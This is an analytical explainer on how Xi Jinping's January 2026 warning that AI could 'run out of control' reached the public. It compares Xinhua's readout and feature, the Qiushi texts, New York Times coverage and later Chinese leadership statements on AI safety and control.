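# Xi Jinping's January 2026 warning that AI must not run out of control, and Chinese thinking on AI safety

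## How do China's leaders make their views on AI known?

On 20 January 2026 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and president of China, spoke about the new five-year plan to the heads of the country's provinces and ministries at the Central Party School in Beijing. Only a small part of the speech was about AI. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times that cites state media, Xi warned the officials that AI must not "spiral out of control" (the January warning).

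Xi gave the warning behind closed doors. Outsiders know what he said from a series of texts that Party and state media released over the next hundred days, and the texts do not match. Much of what Chinese leaders say about AI at home becomes public in this way, so it is hard to weigh a remark without knowing the kind of meeting where it was made and the kind of text it appears in.

Every five years, a congress of the Chinese Communist Party elects a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The Central Committee meets roughly once a year in a plenum, which approves major policy. Between plenums, the Politburo, a body of about two dozen people, runs the Party's affairs. Its Standing Committee, headed by Xi, holds most of the power.

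### The Party School and the Politburo

In most years Xi opens a study session for leading provincial and ministerial officials. He uses the speech to explain the latest plenum's decisions and raise the coming year's main issues, according to Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026). The date and theme vary. The 2022 session ran on 26 and 27 July and dealt with the Party congress due that autumn, according to study material in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *习近平总书记在省部级专题研讨班上的重要讲话精神专题学习* (2022). In 2024 the theme was the Third Plenum, and a reading list from Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) dates the opening report to 29 October. Regulations printed in China Youth Daily (2025) make hosting such sessions a routine duty of party schools.

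The event was for the officials who have to carry out the plan. Premier Li Qiang chaired the opening and the whole Standing Committee attended, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report, *习近平在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班开班式上发表重要讲话* (2026). The participants were the chief officials of every province, of central Party and government departments, of centrally run banks, companies and universities, and of the armed forces. They stayed until 23 January. After Xi's speech they split into discussion groups and studied alone, and on the last afternoon ten of them described what they had learned, according to a Xinhua feature in Guiyang Daily (2026).

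A Politburo collective study session is smaller and keeps to one topic. According to the translators' notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Politburo usually holds its ordinary meeting first, then in the afternoon one or more outside experts lecture and Xi gives a speech on the same topic. The general secretary picks the topic, and the lecturer often ends with recommendations for the Politburo's work, according to the Center for Strategic Translation. The practice dates from 2002. Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities* counted 151 sessions up to mid-2021, about eight a year. The pace has since eased to about seven a year, based on the current Politburo holding its 27th session on 30 July 2026, according to the think tank CSIS (2026).

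Politburo members may not learn much from the study sessions. Gore (2021), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, argued that Xi is surer than his predecessors of where he is taking China and has made the sessions "more of a venue for policy signalling or political charade". The sessions are still useful to outside readers looking for policy signals.

The setting affects how significant a remark on AI is. When Xi devotes a whole Politburo session to AI, the choice of topic is itself evidence that he ranks it high, and the CSET translators knew of only two such sessions up to April 2025. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) covers a related session, held on 30 January 2026, on "future industries". The Party School speech also covers factories, consumer demand, welfare and corruption, so a sentence about AI there is weaker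 evidence of priority, though it goes straight to the officials who would have to act on it.

### From the readout to Qiushi

Xinhua published its readout, the official summary of a closed meeting, on the day Xi spoke. State television broadcast much the same wording, and People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, printed it the next morning. Sinocism's *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026) sets the broadcast wording beside an English translation. Nearly all of the readout is paraphrase, in paragraphs that begin "Xi Jinping pointed out" or "Xi Jinping stressed". A readout is good evidence of who attended and of what the leadership wanted officials to hear first.

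A readout's omissions are much weaker evidence of a leader's views than its contents are. The readout of 20 January never mentions AI by name. It refers only to "the new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation", as one of the factors officials should watch. But the version of the speech that the Party published in April contains a passage on AI, so by the Party's later account, Xi had not skipped the subject.

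Xinhua followed with two longer pieces on 24 January, both of which Guiyang Daily carried. In one, a Party School economist, a provincial planner, a maker of medical scanners and others explain how the speech inspired them. It is useful mainly for showing which lines officials and businesspeople thought it wise to repeat. The other is a *ceji* (侧记), a feature that also describes the campus. It quotes Xi at some length, with the reporters' narration between the quotations. Xinhua, the state news agency, was willing to attribute the quoted words to Xi. The sentences outside the quotation marks might paraphrase Xi, summarize what participants said in their groups, or be the reporters' own comment, and readers cannot tell which from the layout.

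Party and state media publish commentaries alongside leaders' speeches. Xinhua ran a numbered series on the 20 January speech, and Guangxi Medical University (2026) included the first instalment in a study pack for its staff. Such articles show which points the propaganda system wants people to learn, but their writers may add emphasis that Xi did not give. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a RAND study of how the Party uses language, Wang (2025) writes that unsigned editorials rank highest at People's Daily, followed by articles by a "commentator" and then ordinary signed pieces, and that other Party outlets appear to use the same order.

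The last form is the text published under Xi's own name in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, which prints his speeches months or sometimes years later. *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (Xi, 2026) appeared there on 30 April. This version is the most authoritative statement of what the Party stands behind, but a less reliable record of what Xi said in the hall, because editors had clearly changed it. In the January feature, Xi tells officials not to throw away the strengths of traditional industry out of love for the new, explaining that "old" does not mean backward and that what is backward should go. Qiushi kept the instruction but cut the explanation, along with a blunt line about officials who dump their problems on their successors. The January readout named the international situation as a factor to watch, whereas the corresponding passage in Qiushi gives AI and China's shrinking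 population as examples. If a sentence is missing from Qiushi, one can infer only that the Party did not choose to print it there, and Xi may still have said it.

### Why a changed phrase matters

Much of this prose is repetitive by design. The Party states its policies in fixed phrases, called *tifa* (提法), and expects officials to repeat them word for word. According to Wang, leaders and their researchers argue over wording in internal documents that the public does not see. Once they agree, Party media publish the phrase, and lower-level officials show loyalty by using it in their own speeches and reports, a practice called *biaotai* (表态), or declaring one's position. The Party treats these phrases as exact findings, so rewording one changes the policy behind it. China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) describes tifa as "always used deliberately, never profligately".

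A change of one adjective can therefore signal a policy decision. With the reforms of 2013, the Party began describing the role of markets in allocating resources as "decisive" rather than "fundamental", which according to Wang was meant to rule out excessive state interference. Analysts pay the same attention to omissions. China Media Project's *Our Quick Take on Xi Jinping's Report* noted that Xi's report to the 2017 congress left out a familiar phrase requiring the Party to "act within the scope of the law".

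Wang's longest example is the formula Chinese leaders usually use to discuss technological risk, including risk from AI. From 2002 the Party's rule was that development came first. In April 2014 Xi set out the doctrine of holistic national security, which extends security to the economy, society, technology and other fields and puts political security at the top. Over the following months he tried out several slogans that gave security equal weight with development, but they did not catch on. The plenum communiqué of 2015 and the five-year plan that followed still favoured development. A settled version, "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), moved from Xi's speeches into the collective documents only in 2020. Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. Wang takes the six-year gap as a sign of quiet resistance among Party leaders.

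The same example shows the method's weakness. Nobody in 2014 could have known from public texts that Xi was meeting resistance, because the silence became meaningful only when the chorus began. Wang concedes that reading tifa is "an art rather than a science", and criticises the common shortcut of counting words in a single document. Many analysts stressed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 congress report, against 54 times in 2017. The Party's newspaper for cadres had warned against such counting ten years earlier. A phrase's importance depends on where it appears, whose authority is behind it and whether other Party bodies take it up. Even then, the repetition may be insincere. A local official told one researcher that a report to superiors is no good unless it mentions their pet projects.

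Specialists also disagree about how to read official statements. DigiChina's *Forum*, hosted at Stanford University, asked several of them about Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 Politburo session. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw it as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, thought the wording was stronger but the policy was much the same. All three readings are defensible, which is a reason for caution about any argument that rests on one new adjective, and a stronger reason for caution about a striking sentence that appears only once, in a feature article and not as a direct quotation.

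### Anquan, controllable, loss of control

Translation adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, his keynote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) asked of a world in which algorithms take part in decisions, "安全如何保障?" Translated as "How do we ensure safety?", this is a question about whether the system works, such as whether the car brakes or the hospital software picks the right dose. Translated as "How do we ensure security?", it brings to mind hackers, stolen data and the stability of the state. Xi may well have meant both.

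The choice between "security" and "safety" when translating 安全 can make policy appear to have changed when it hasn't. The phrase 安全、可靠、可控 appeared in both the 2018 Politburo session and the 2025 readout. DigiChina translated it in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while CSET's version of the 2025 readout has "safety, reliability, and controllability". Someone comparing the English texts might conclude that Beijing had moved from worrying about security to worrying about safety.

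"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is just as ambiguous, and the 2025 readout uses it in two senses. Xi called there for AI chips and software that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". The term is about suppliers, though the translation could be misread as referring to autonomous machines. DigiChina's editor explains its first half as freedom from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference". Where the readout calls for AI itself to be controllable, the word may mean that human operators keep control of a system, that the Party controls what the system tells people, or that the system is protected against intruders. Only context can show which meaning is intended, and official texts often provide very little.

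"Loss of control" translates *shikong* (失控), an ordinary word that can also describe a skidding car or an epidemic. AI researchers usually use the English term more narrowly, for an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot rein in. Official Chinese usage can be wider. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, the Qiushi text of his 30 January speech on future industries, Xi (2026) lists technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data as new kinds of risk. The phrase refers to technology in general, and the cause could be a machine, a careless company or a criminal.

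Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

It also matters which part of the state is speaking, since each has its own habitual sense of anquan:

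- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content and is the main regulator of AI services for the public.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards for cybersecurity and AI safety.
- The Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence and counter-espionage.
- The Foreign Ministry presents China's position on AI to other governments and at the United Nations.

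## What did Xi say about AI in January 2026, and how do we know?

Xi called AI an epoch-making technology in his 20 January speech. Xinhua quoted those words directly four days later, and there is little reason to doubt them. The warning about AI running out of control is harder to trace. The same Xinhua article uses the Chinese for "out of control", but in a sentence with no quotation marks and no named speaker, and the Party's published text of the 20 January speech does not contain the phrase. It does appear in the published text of Xi's speech to the Politburo on 30 January, where it refers to new technologies in general.

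### The first official reports

The readout of Xi's speech never names AI. Its call to prevent risks comes after passages on welfare and social order. *Xi Addresses Key Provincial & Ministerial Officials on 15th FYP* (2026), from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, translates the call as "Development and security must be coordinated, various risks effectively prevented and resolved". Xi may have had AI in mind, but the same words would also apply to bank failures or floods.

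Beside the readout of Xi's speech, People's Daily ran the opening of a commentary on the political advantages of five-year plans, which did not name AI either. On 25 January, Xinhua published an English report for foreign readers, *Governors, ministers, executives prioritize key five-year tasks* (2026). AI appears in it only as something to build. The chairman of China Mobile, a state telecoms company, wanted more AI infrastructure and more research on "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. The report left out Xi's remarks on AI, which had already appeared in Chinese newspapers.

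### Xinhua's feature of 24 January

The remarks became public through a feature by Xinhua reporters Yang Weihan and Zhang Yan. Xinhua released it on 24 January, and Party newspapers carried it the next day. Guiyang Daily and Qingdao Daily (2026) have the same wording on AI, so a local editor is unlikely to have changed it.

Part of the feature discusses pairs of goals that officials have to balance, such as new and old industries, or the domestic and international economy. The reporters say these pairs came up often at the study session, and they place AI under the pair of development and security.

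The passage opens with Xi telling officials at the opening ceremony that frontier technologies such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology are all emerging at once, and that AI attracts the most attention. He said people regard AI as "another epoch-making major technological change" (又一个划时代的重大技术变革), after the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All of this is inside quotation marks. The words "is regarded as" (被认为是) show that Xi was reporting a common opinion of AI, though he gave no sign of disagreeing with it.

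The quotation ends there. The next paragraph begins with "however" (然而) and warns that frontier technologies such as AI, "once improperly applied" (一旦应用不当), will cause security problems such as false information and data theft, "and even lead to a risk of technology getting out of control" (甚至导致技术失控风险). It calls for dealing with problems early and while they are small, anticipating and preventing them, and handling the matter prudently (抓早抓小、预判预防、审慎把握).

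Neither of these two sentences has a named speaker. The next one doesn't either. It says that rough seas make it all the more important to balance development and security, and it reads like the reporters' own comment. Xi is then quoted recalling that at the first session of this kind after the 2012 Party congress, "what I focused on was security". So Xi did talk about security at the Party School, but the quotation doesn't show that he was talking about AI when he did.

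On 26 January the consultancy Trivium China wrote that Xinhua had "disclosed" the discussion of AI, which is right. It also wrote that the balance between development and security risks had "featured prominently" at the session, but that claim rests on a few sentences in a long article that has much more about how officials should behave.

### How newspapers reported the speech

The New York Times had published Meaghan Tobin and Xinyun Wu's article reporting the January warning by 2 February. In The Star's reprint, the reporters cite "state media" without naming an outlet. Their account closely follows the feature and covers the same points in the same order: the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then loss of control, then early action, prevention and prudence. They must have used either the feature or another official account with very similar wording.

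The English is stronger than the Chinese in several respects. The Times presents Xi as the speaker throughout and has him warning that China "must not let" the technology spiral out of control, whereas the Chinese sentence only describes a possible outcome. The Times also applies the warning to AI alone, while the Chinese refers to "frontier technologies such as AI" (人工智能等前沿技术), which in the preceding sentence include quantum technology and biotechnology. The English omits the condition about improper application and adds the word "spiral", since 失控 means only that control is lost.

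The Xinhua feature does not provide a record of Xi's words for the sentence containing the warning, although reporters' quotation marks around "spiral out of control" suggest that they had one. Attributing the warning to Xi was still understandable, because his name opens the passage and "however" ties the warning to what he has just said.

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, also covered the speech. *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarizes the Post's account, including Xi's description of AI as an epoch-making change and his comparisons with the industrial revolution and the early internet. The summary doesn't mention loss of control. It reports a caution about investment instead, with Xi telling officials that they must not "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". Tom's Hardware took this as a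 warning against an AI spending race, but in the Chinese texts the line is about new industries generally.

The same quotation suggests that the feature may not have been the only official source. In Tom's Hardware it begins "When developing new quality productive forces", using Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. The quotation in the feature lacks those words, but the Qiushi text, published three months later, has nearly the same opening. The South China Morning Post may have had a fuller official account of the speech, or it may have added the words itself to make the sentence clear.

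Tom's Hardware also reports that Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" approach to technological bottlenecks. That phrase does not appear in the readout, the feature or the Qiushi text of the 20 January speech, though Xi used a version of it at the Politburo ten days later. It could have come from a fuller account of the Party School speech or from a different speech. If there was a fuller account, the Times could have used it too, and that account might have attributed the warning to Xi.

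### The Party's text of the 20 January speech

Xi's speech as printed in Qiushi on 30 April has three parts. The first praises five-year plans as a political advantage, the second explains the plenum's decisions, and the third discusses the Party's ability to carry them out. Xi mentions AI once, near the start of the second part, where he tells officials to watch for changes in China's situation and gives two examples.

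One example is the new technological revolution, "represented by AI" (以人工智能为代表). Xi said it was advancing ever faster and creating new ways of producing, living, studying and working. It had helped many kinds of development, he said, but "has also brought some latent dangers" (同时也带来一些潜在隐患). Officials therefore faced "new and higher demands" in "using opportunities well to pursue development" (用好机遇抓发展) and "strengthening governance to avoid risks" (加强治理避风险). The other example is China's shrinking population.

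The speech has a single sentence on AI and a whole paragraph on officials who build vanity projects. It does not contain the word 失控 ("out of control") or mention the steam engine, false information or data theft.

Xi discusses national security later in the second part, calling security "the precondition of development" (安全是发展的前提), but he doesn't mention AI there. If he spoke in the published order, the Xinhua reporters joined remarks from two places when they put AI under development and security.

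"Latent dangers" is much vaguer than "out of control". The Chinese word, 隐患, is common in workplace and fire safety, where it can mean, for example, faulty wiring that has not yet caused a fire. In the Qiushi text, Xi does not say what the dangers of AI are, who might cause them or how bad they could be.

### The 30 January speech

Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave a lecture to the Politburo before Xi spoke to it about future industries on 30 January. The main message is in the title of the official English report, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026). The Chinese readout covers the dangers of new technology in part of one sentence. In CSIS's translation, Xi calls for effective regulation and a balance between development and security, and tells officials to "guard against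 related risks" (防范相关风险).

The full text of Xi's speech was available by 31 May, when the news site Huanqiu posted it from issue 11 of Qiushi. Where the readout has "guard against related risks", Xi calls in the Qiushi text for systems to monitor technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The words on either side are the same in both versions. He says China should use these systems to prepare for the "new types of risk" (新型风险) mentioned earlier: technology getting out of control, ethical failures and data abuse.

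Xinhua seems to have shortened a list to the general phrase "related risks". Qiushi's editors could have added the list in the four months they had, so the text doesn't prove that Xi read it aloud. Still, "related risks" is a natural way to abbreviate a list, and the readout left out other details that sound like Xi speaking. In Qiushi he tells local governments not to "burn money" (烧钱) on fashionable projects, and he compares officials who don't understand new technology to the blind men feeling an elephant.

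The speech doesn't contain the ordinary Chinese term for AI (人工智能). Xi names the main fields as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, embodied AI and sixth-generation mobile networks. His warning about technology getting out of control therefore covers AI in robots, but it would also cover a microbe escaping from a biomanufacturing plant. This complicates but doesn't disprove the view that Xi first spoke of AI loss of control in July 2026.

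The warning is also a small part of a speech about getting ahead in technology, and Xi discusses the dangers only in the last of his five points. He wants "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to end China's dependence on foreign technology in key areas. He wants regulation to give companies flexibility while keeping them well managed, to create a good environment for innovation and industry. He does not suggest slowing any of the six fields down because of the risks.

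The table lists the versions by date of publication.

| Date published | Document | Wording | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Readout of Xi's Party School speech | "New round of technological revolution"; AI not named | Official, but heavily shortened |
| 24 January | Xinhua feature, in Guiyang Daily | "Epoch-making" in quotation marks; 技术失控风险 outside them | Strong for the quoted words, uncertain for the rest |
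| After 20 January | South China Morning Post, as summarised by Tom's Hardware | "Epoch-making"; no loss of control | Second-hand |
| 31 January | Readout of the Politburo session, from CSIS | "Related risks" | Official, but heavily shortened |
| By 2 February | New York Times, reprinted in The Star | "Spiral out of control" | Press account citing unnamed state media |
| 30 April | Xi's 20 January speech in Qiushi | "Latent dangers" (潜在隐患) | Authoritative for the Party's position, but edited |
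| By 31 May | Xi's 30 January speech in Qiushi | "Technology getting out of control" (技术失控) | Authoritative but edited, and not specific to AI |

### Why the versions differ

Xinhua quoted the steam engine comparison directly in January, so someone must have edited it out before Qiushi published its version in April.

The editors removed other quoted remarks too. In the feature, Xi recalls hearing foreign leaders praise China's five-year plans at diplomatic events, but Qiushi has only an impersonal line about international praise. Qiushi also omits his remark about focusing on security after the 2012 congress. Zhejiang Daily (2026) quoted another missing comment on 26 February, in which Xi said that local leadership teams would soon change, so it was a good time to talk about how officials should seek achievements. Much of the removed material was personal or tied to the moment. The editors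 may well have reduced a passage about the steam engine, data theft and loss of control to "latent dangers".

Qiushi also made small changes to sentences it kept. Where Xi praises hard work, the feature has 苦干实干 and Qiushi has the same two words in reverse order. Zhejiang Daily already had the Qiushi order in February, so a revised text may have existed by then, although a copying error could also explain the difference.

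失控 can have been edited out only if Xi said it, and the structure of the passage suggests that he may have. In both the feature and Qiushi, Xi praises the new technology, warns about its dangers, and then calls on officials to manage them. The unattributed sentence in the feature appears where Qiushi has "latent dangers", so the reporters were probably summarising something Xi had said about risk. The speech of 30 January, only ten days later, adds some support, because it includes the phrase 技术失控 under Xi's name, next to a concern about data.

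But Qiushi printed 技术失控 in its issue 11 text of the 30 January speech, so its editors evidently had no rule against the phrase. If Xi had used it on 20 January, they could have kept it in issue 9 as well. They may have cut it for length or because they preferred a more general sentence, but Xi may also never have said it in that speech.

The missing quotation marks are another reason for doubt. Yang and Zhang quoted Xi often, including a jab at officials who prefer "putting on a show" (做秀) to "doing things" (做事), so they could have quoted him on technology getting out of control. Perhaps they compressed several of his sentences into one and could no longer present it as a quotation. Or they may have written the warning themselves, as they did with other comments in the article.

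The warning could also have come from someone else at the session, since officials spent much of the four days in discussion and the reporters drew on what they said. But elsewhere in the feature, the reporters usually make clear when they are quoting a participant, for example "a student from the western region", and they don't do so here. Xi is also unlikely to have made the remark in a second speech, because the official reports mention him speaking only at the opening.

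The rest is press paraphrase. Even if Xi did mention 技术失控 on 20 January, the Times turned a looser Chinese sentence into an order that China "must not let" AI spiral out of control.

Xi probably mentioned loss of control in the 20 January speech, as the most serious in a series of harms that began with false information. But the evidence is indirect and too weak to justify quoting him as saying those words. "Latent dangers" is a safer direct quotation from the speech about the risks of AI.

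## Had Chinese leaders said this before, and have they said it since?

Chinese leaders have asked for "controllable" AI since 2018, so a warning about control in January 2026 was not unusual. The phrase "loss of control" (失控) is rarer, and the earliest known text under Xi's own name that applies it to AI is the Shanghai speech, his keynote to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Since 2018, the leaders have added much more about what officials should build to deal with AI risk than about what the risk is.

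### From 2018 to Davos

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, according to CSET. China had published a national AI plan with targets to 2030 the year before. Xi used the session to call for the "healthy development" of AI, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society recalled in DigiChina's 2025 forum. The session's main legacy on risk was the demand that AI be 安全、可靠、可控, or "safe, reliable and controllable", which Xi was still repeating in 2026.

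In 2018, ChatGPT was still four years away, and officials knew AI mainly as software that recognised faces or recommended videos. Xi was almost certainly not thinking of today's chatbots and agents when he used the word "controllable" that year. The phrase stayed the same as the technology changed, so its appearance in a later speech is not evidence of a new worry.

In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum adopted a decision calling on the state to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI translated it in DigiChina. This told officials to set up systems and carried the authority of the whole Central Committee, whereas the 2018 phrase came from a news agency's summary of a meeting and only described a quality that AI ought to have. But it was one short line in a long programme of reforms, and anquan, the word translated as "safety",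 also means "security", so the oversight could deal with hackers and forbidden content as easily as with dangerous models.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke about AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He compared it to a car's brakes, which a driver has to trust before pressing the accelerator. He was presenting safety as a condition for developing AI quickly, and did not suggest slowing down. His audience was foreign politicians and executives, so his remarks are weaker evidence of what the leadership wanted from its own officials.

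### The April 2025 Politburo session

Xi gave those officials much fuller instructions on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo held its second session on AI. The topic was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. Xinhua's account of Xi's speech runs to six paragraphs in the bilingual version from CSIS. The first praises China's progress and admits weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. The next three are about catching up: chips and software, then data and industry, then funding and education. The fifth covers risk, and the sixth covers international cooperation.

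The paragraph on risk is only two sentences long. In the first, Xi says AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities, but also unprecedented risks and challenges". In the Chinese, the opportunities are 前所未有 (never had before) and the risks are 前所未遇 (never met before). Wagner and Zhou wrote in DigiChina that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks unprecedented before. Still, Xi put the opportunities first and described them in equally strong terms.

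The second sentence tells officials what to do. They should "hasten" (加紧) to write and improve laws, policies, norms for using AI and ethical standards. They should also build a system with three parts:

- technology monitoring (技术监测), to follow what AI can do and how people are using it
- risk warning (风险预警), to raise the alarm before a danger becomes a disaster
- emergency response (应急响应), to deal with an incident once it has begun

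These measures are new, but their goal of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" dates from 2018. A government that wants an emergency response system for AI must think that something could go wrong quickly and on a scale that companies could not handle alone. That could be a model acting against its operators' wishes, but it could also be a cyberattack, a wave of fake videos or the failure of a service that hospitals depend on.

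The exact wording in the April readout of Xi's remarks was new, but the idea had been circulating among officials for years. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in China's AI ethics guidelines of 2021 and in the national emergency plan as revised in February 2025. They were more struck by how much space the readout gave the subject, since documents at this level usually deal with AI safety in a sentence or two.

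In the readout, Xi named no particular risk. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered frontier risk (severe harm from the most capable models). They wrote that China's rules at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, but that its standards bodies and security experts were increasingly writing about advanced risks, including existential ones. Helen Toner's evidence in the same DigiChina forum suggests the session did not cover frontier risk. The readout does not mention large language models, agents or general-purpose AI, and the expert who lectured the Politburo, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the fields then booming.

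Neither argument is conclusive. A professor of computer vision can lecture on language models, and the readout omits what Zheng told the Politburo. But there is no positive evidence that the leaders discussed AI escaping human control in April 2025, and the readout would look much the same if they had talked only about fraud, privacy and censorship.

The specialists also disagreed about what would follow. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expected new regulation soon. Wagner and Zhou were not sure Xi's call for haste would make much difference, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought Beijing was more likely to promote very powerful AI and look for new ways to govern it, and rejected the idea that the Party would suppress it for fear of losing control. The readout supports her view, since Xi asked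 for faster rules and faster development in the same speech and never suggested that one should wait for the other.

### The premier and the scientists

In January 2026 Xi spoke at the Party School of AI's "latent dangers" and, ten days later, spoke at the Politburo of technology getting out of control. If he had meant these remarks to change the government's priorities, Premier Li Qiang would have been among the first to act on them. On 11 February Li chaired a study session on AI for the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the briefing, and Ding Xuexiang took part.

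Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) contains no warning. Li wanted technical breakthroughs, large-scale commercial use, and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity. Governance came near the end of his list, after exchanges with other countries. He asked for improvements to "laws, policy frameworks, application standards and ethical guidelines", almost the same list of rules as in April 2025, but without the monitoring, early warning and emergency response included then.

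Their absence may mean little, because Xinhua wrote the report for foreign readers, and its English account of the January study session had also left out Xi's remarks on AI. Even so, twelve days after Xi's speech to the Politburo, Chinese state media presented a cabinet meeting on AI as being almost entirely about growth.

Xi returned to the subject on 8 July, before about 4,300 scientists and officials in the Great Hall of the People. The event combined the national science awards with meetings of China's two main academies and its largest scientific association. Most of his remarks on AI were encouraging or urgent. He described it as booming, listed it first among the frontier fields where the state should plan major projects, and warned that the situation "spurs people on, and also presses them" (形势催人，也逼人).

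The last of Xi's six points was governance. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), he wanted clearer ethical standards in key fields and better systems for risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had asked for such systems for AI in April 2025, and now wanted them for science and technology as a whole.

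The line that attracted the most attention described AI as a double-edged sword. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) quotes the speech's warning of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" and concludes that Xi's tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The double-edged sword phrase does not appear in Xinhua's English report or in state television's summary. Trivium China cites Xinhua, which released the speech itself on the evening of 8 July.

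A commentary in Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, used nearly the same words on 17 July. It called the "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑效应) of AI and other frontier technologies "increasingly apparent" (日益显现), without attributing the phrase to Xi. The match is too close to be a coincidence, and Trivium China cannot have taken the words from the commentary because it published its note a week earlier. Both probably took them from Xi, though the attribution to him rests on Trivium's quotation.

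Trivium's reading of the change in tone seems partly right. The 20 January speech called the dangers of AI "latent", and by July they were becoming visible. But the commentary's examples are algorithmic discrimination, the replacement of workers and leaks of private data. Those harms had already begun, and none of them involves a machine that people cannot control. The commentator may have chosen the examples without guidance from above. But if they reflect what Xi meant, he was more worried in July than in January about familiar problems, and Trivium's "is going wrong" does not refer to loss of control.

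The commentator went further than Xi in one respect, complaining that China still had no law dedicated to supervising AI safety. The newspaper wanted rules to cover a technology's whole life, from approval of the research project to supervision of the finished product.

The 8 July speech is easier for outsiders to verify than the January speeches. Xi delivered it to thousands of people, Xinhua published the text the same day, and the People's Publishing House printed a booklet within a week, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026). The Party took more than three months to publish the 20 January speech.

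### The Shanghai speech, clause by clause

Nine days after addressing the scientists, Xi appeared in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. The event was also a diplomatic meeting on AI governance, and the audience included presidents and prime ministers of several countries and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The Chinese text of Xi's speech and an official English translation, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), came out that day.

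Xi offered four "observations", and the second is about risk. The table sets its clauses beside the April 2025 readout.

| Official English | Chinese | In the April 2025 readout? |
|---|---|---|
| AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" | 人工智能应当成为人类的可信工具 | No |
| "inherent and secondary risks" | 内生和衍生风险 | No, only "risks and challenges" |
| Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | 法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | Yes, in nearly the same words |
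| "prevent abuses and malicious use" | 防范滥用恶用 | No |
| "ensure that AI is always under human control" | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | No, only "controllable" |
| Oppose "overstretching the national security concept" | 反对……泛化国家安全概念 | No |

The first clause is a little weaker in Chinese than in English. The verb is 成为, "become", so AI ought to *become* a trusted tool, which implies that it may not be one yet. "Tool" is also an odd choice, because the conference's theme was "intelligent partners" (智能伙伴), and a few minutes earlier Xi had asked how people should get along with machines once they begin to think, a question that doesn't arise with ordinary tools. Perhaps Xi wanted to stress that people should stay in charge even if the machines turn out to be more than tools.

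Xi did not explain "inherent and secondary risks". The Chinese words mean roughly "arising from within" and "derived". The conference chair's statement, which People's Daily printed on the same page as the speech, applies both words to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It calls for stronger "inherent safety" (内生安全) in the agents and for dealing with "risks derived from application" (应用衍生风险). If Xi's speechwriters used the words in the same way, inherent risks come from the AI system and secondary ones from what people do with it.

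Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, made a similar suggestion in DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech. She thought the distinction might be a sign that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. He may well, but an inherent flaw could simply be a tendency to invent facts or leak private data, so the phrase covers alignment without singling it out. Arcesati did not think the speech made clear whether China's leaders share that concern.

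The monitoring and emergency clause repeats instructions Xi gave Chinese officials at the Politburo in April 2025. In Shanghai he recommended the same measures to every country.

"Always under human control" is the clearest clause in the passage. Unlike "controllable", it cannot mean independence from foreign suppliers, and political control is not the obvious reading, though the clause doesn't specify which humans Xi meant. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in October 2023, had already called for AI to remain under human control.

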